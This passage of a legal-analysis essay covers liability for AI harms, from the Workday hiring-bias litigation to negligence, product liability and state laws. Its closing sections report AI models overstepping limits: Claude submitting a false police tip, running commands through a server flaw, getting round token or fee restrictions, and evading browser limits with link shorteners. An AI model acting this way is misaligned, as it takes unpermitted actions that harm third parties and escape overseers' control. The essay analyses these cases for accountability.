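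Lin's order gives an example of what could happen without agent liability. A vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers that use it. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor is not their agent, nobody is liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination.

Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed in the same order, but his disparate-impact claim, which required no sign of intent, survived. He had applied to many employers in different industries, for jobs he said he was qualified for, and was screened out every time. Lin thought this was enough, at that early stage, to suggest that the employers' shared software was screening applicants on something other than qualifications. A single employer's rejection would have been much weaker evidence. A vendor that serves thousands of employers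 can therefore be easier to sue over a pattern of rejections than any one of its customers.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be enormous. Lin did not see the group's size as a reason to keep applicants from learning about the case. She had decided only that the applicants shared a question that a court could answer for all of them, not that the tools discriminate.

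Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin's June 2026 ruling extended the case by letting California's discrimination law also cover people outside the state who were seeking jobs outside it. She allowed this because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

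Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. This is nearly the same as the hiring example, with people with disabilities as group B. Federal disability law forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities unless the criteria are job related and necessary to the business, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone at Workday thought of gaps as a sign of illness.

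Workday calls the claims false. It told reporters that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that they look only at job qualifications, not at traits like race, age or disability. The first point bears on whether Workday is an agent. The second is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to a claim of disparate impact. Workday also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups, which is more relevant to disparate impact, and the plaintiffs will presumably want to see the results.

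### Reasonable care instead of intent

*Mobley* relied on disparate impact, but that doctrine covers only harm to protected groups, and the federal government has stopped enforcing it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a more general approach. They worry that if liability depends on intent, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with an AI program, which has no intentions.

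They offer two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court can ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. Either way, people and companies are liable, and a company owes the same care whether it uses a program or an employee.

Ayres and Balkin think this is fair because the law demands proof of a guilty mind mostly to protect human freedom. If every honest error about a politician could lead to a lawsuit, people might stop writing about politicians. A program has no such freedom, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence it. But its developer might fear one and release a less useful product. Requiring only reasonable precautions reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

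They develop their proposal for defamation and copyright. In discrimination law, the first remedy would conflict with *Feeney*, which held that foreseeing a harm is not the same as intending it. If courts presumed that a hiring model intends every foreseeable consequence, much of disparate impact would become intentional discrimination, and employers would lose the business necessity defense. Holding people to a standard of care seems better, because it creates a duty without treating the harm as intentional.

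That duty could fall on several companies at once. Ayres and Balkin imagine one company that trains a base model, a second that fine-tunes it and a third that offers it to the public. Each company's duties depend on its role and may include choosing training data carefully, testing thoroughly, filtering harmful outputs and updating the system as problems appear. Users have duties too. Someone who asks a language model about a neighbor's crimes should check the answer before publishing it.

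This standard is usually negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. As in *Quoine*, it is generally enough to foresee the type of harm. Learned failures are often foreseeable in that sense. It would have been hard to predict exactly what the CoinRun agent would do, but since that experiment every developer has had reason to check for goals that always coincide in training.

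Developers can also foresee more as research comes out. A developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code before anyone had reported emergent misalignment could hardly have expected the model to praise Nazis. Now that the effect has been reported, a developer who does the same and tests only the model's coding would have a poor excuse for missing such behavior.

But negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage. An applicant who never got an interview has usually suffered neither, so she still needs discrimination law.

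### Defective products and state laws

Product liability depends more on the product than on the seller's conduct. Under the modern American rule, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. This test resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative in disparate impact law. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

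The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and covers AI systems that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Member countries must have it in their national law by that date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

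Even so, the directive would not help the applicants in the hiring example. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, and under its preamble discrimination alone is not a ground for liability. Manufacturers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member countries may limit this. The first developer to produce emergent misalignment might have qualified for that defense. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help people sue over AI systems when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

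American states have taken different routes:

- **Illinois** looks at effects. Since January 1, 2026, employers there may not use AI in hiring and other employment decisions if the effect is discrimination against a protected class. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for one.
- **Colorado** chose something closer to negligence. Its 2024 AI Act, as passed, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law, so its original text is a better guide to how such a duty might look than to what companies in Colorado owe anyone.
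- **California** removed an excuse. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 prevents a company from treating the model as a separate wrongdoer, a move that worried Ayres and Balkin. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that its system did not cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant also needs another law that makes the harm wrongful.

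### Reckless and negligent discrimination

None of these laws deals very well with an employer who neither wants a disparity nor tries to prevent it. The food delivery company that penalized some absences may have been such an employer. Two legal scholars have argued that Title VII should cover these cases.

In *Negligent Discrimination* (1993), David Oppenheimer proposed holding employers liable when they fail to take reasonable steps against discrimination that they know about or should expect. Stephanie Bornstein's *Reckless Discrimination* (2017) requires more than carelessness. It argues that an employer should count as discriminating intentionally if it knows its decisions are prone to bias, has a practical way to reduce that bias, and disregards the risk.

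Suppose a vendor warns an employer that models trained on past hires often copy earlier managers' prejudices, and offers a one-day test for this. The employer declines the test and uses the model for a year. Under Oppenheimer's standard, the employer would be liable if a reasonable employer would have run the test. Bornstein's standard would also require that the employer understood the warning, as this one did.

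Title VII already uses both ideas. An employer is liable for harassment between coworkers if it knew or should have known about the harassment and did not stop it. An employee who proves intentional discrimination can also win punitive damages if the employer was recklessly indifferent to the employee's rights. But neither rule lets an ordinary applicant prove disparate treatment by showing recklessness alone, and *Feeney* makes it hard to argue that indifference is a purpose. Bornstein's proposal would fit better in a statute than in the existing case law. It would also have an advantage over disparate impact, because the applicant would be complaining about something the employer did knowingly, which even critics of disparate impact tend to consider blameworthy.

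### Is there a responsibility gap?

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary program meets both conditions. But a learning machine keeps changing its behavior in response to its surroundings, so its manufacturer can no longer predict or fully control it. Matthias argues that it would then be unjust to blame the manufacturer and pointless to blame the machine. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

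Matthias was right that developers can't predict everything a model will do. The usual reply is that they can still be held responsible for choosing the data, the objective, the tests and when to release the model. Similarly, a drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash but can still be held responsible for deciding to drive. Deborah Johnson adds in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that if companies release machines nobody can answer for, it is because people allowed it, not because it was unavoidable.

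The reply works well when someone took an unreasonable risk, but less well when the developer was careful. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 sensible tests, sees no failures and releases a model that then fails once in 2,000 requests. The harm is real, but it isn't obvious what the developer should have done differently, and Matthias would call this a responsibility gap.

He seems to be right about blame, but a company can have to pay for harm it isn't to blame for. Under strict liability, which was common long before AI, a company pays for certain harms however careful it was. A company that profits from a model can insure against its rare failures more easily than strangers can.

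The reply is harder to apply to the auction example than to a single learning machine, because both advertisers behaved reasonably and neither could have seen the gap from its own records. Only the platform could watch the whole auction, which is a good reason to give it the duty to look for such gaps.

### Once the developer knows

Once a developer discovers a failure, it loses whatever excuse ignorance provided. In the hiring example, suppose the employer screens 1,000 new applicants a month. The old model gives group B 120 interviews a month, and the retrained model would give it 150 and predict length of stay just as well. The employer learns about the retrained model after the first month but keeps the old one for five more. Over the six months, group B gets 180 fewer interviews than it would have with the retrained model, and it loses 150 of those after the employer knew about the alternative.

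Those 150 are easier to challenge under almost every rule. If the employer can justify its old model, Title VII's third step applies only when the employer refuses an alternative, which requires knowing about it. In a negligence case, the foreseeability of the harm would no longer be in doubt. Keeping the model could be reckless in Bornstein's sense, though it still need not be intentional under *Feeney*.

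If knowledge brings liability, a company may prefer not to test. The Singapore Court of Appeal's answer is to treat people who shut their eyes to the obvious as if they knew. Lawyers call this Nelsonian knowledge, after the admiral who is said to have held a telescope to his blind eye. But a learned failure may not be obvious to anyone who hasn't looked for it. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, handle this better. They make it relevant to an employer's case whether it tested for bias and what it did about the results.

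Looking for misbehavior can take a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security exercises. That search missed a January 2026 incident, which the company found only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A rule that counted only actual knowledge would treat Anthropic as ignorant of the January incident for those seven months, even though the evidence existed, and would treat a company that never searched as ignorant indefinitely.

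Switching a system off isn't always the right response to discovering a failure. If the only alternative to the hiring model is the managers it learned from, group B might do no better without it. But an employer that keeps the model for this reason should be able to show that it compared the model with the managers and is working on something better.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the police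 did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

Two days after telling the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
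- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of Claude's own browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Nobody seems to have designed this misbehavior, but people did write the tasks, and part of the failure was specified in them. An instruction to carry out invented tasks on random webpages will sooner or later lead to a page with a form that has real consequences. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the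 failures. The company added that it can't rely on good instructions alone, because ambiguous tasks come up every day. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given, and that tendency appears to be learned.

The false tip is a good test of the legal options because a person who had sent it might have committed a crime.

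| Legal route | What someone would have to show | Result for the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's law on false reports | Someone pretended to have information while knowing they had none | No person at Anthropic is known to have been aware of it |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused foreseeable damage | Carelessness is arguable, but there was hardly any damage |
| EU product liability | A defective product caused injury or another listed harm | No listed harm |
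| California's AB 316 | Some other law makes the harm wrongful | It would remove an excuse but not create a claim |
| Disparate impact | A practice harmed a protected group more than others | Nobody has alleged this |

In the first row, the law requires a guilty mind, and no person had one. Gervais and Nay might attribute the model's apparent purpose to the company. Ayres and Balkin would instead require Anthropic to have acted reasonably, even though the law requires knowledge when a human sends the tip. That standard seems sensible for making a company pay or change its practices, but it would be harsh for convicting an engineer of a crime.

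Whether Anthropic was careless depends on what precautions would have cost. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known American formula, it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an agent visits 100,000 random pages and sends something harmful from 1 in 10,000 of them, and each harmful message costs outsiders $500 in wasted work. The expected harm is 10 messages × $500 = $5,000. If engineers could spend $2,000 to stop the agent from submitting forms, they should. These figures are invented, but blocking forms during a test is probably cheap, and a false lead that reached a murder investigation could cost far more than $500.

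The other problem is that the tip did almost no damage, and most liability rules apply only after damage. The police could not recover much for a message that went to a spam folder. A regulator with the power to demand reports of near misses would be more useful here than a court, since the same behavior could do serious harm on another website.

After Anthropic learned of the behavior, it notified the agencies and briefed the White House, and Fortune reports that it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These steps count in Anthropic's favor, but they also show what it knew and when. If it restores live access and a later model sends another false tip, the company will have trouble arguing that it could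 not have foreseen this.
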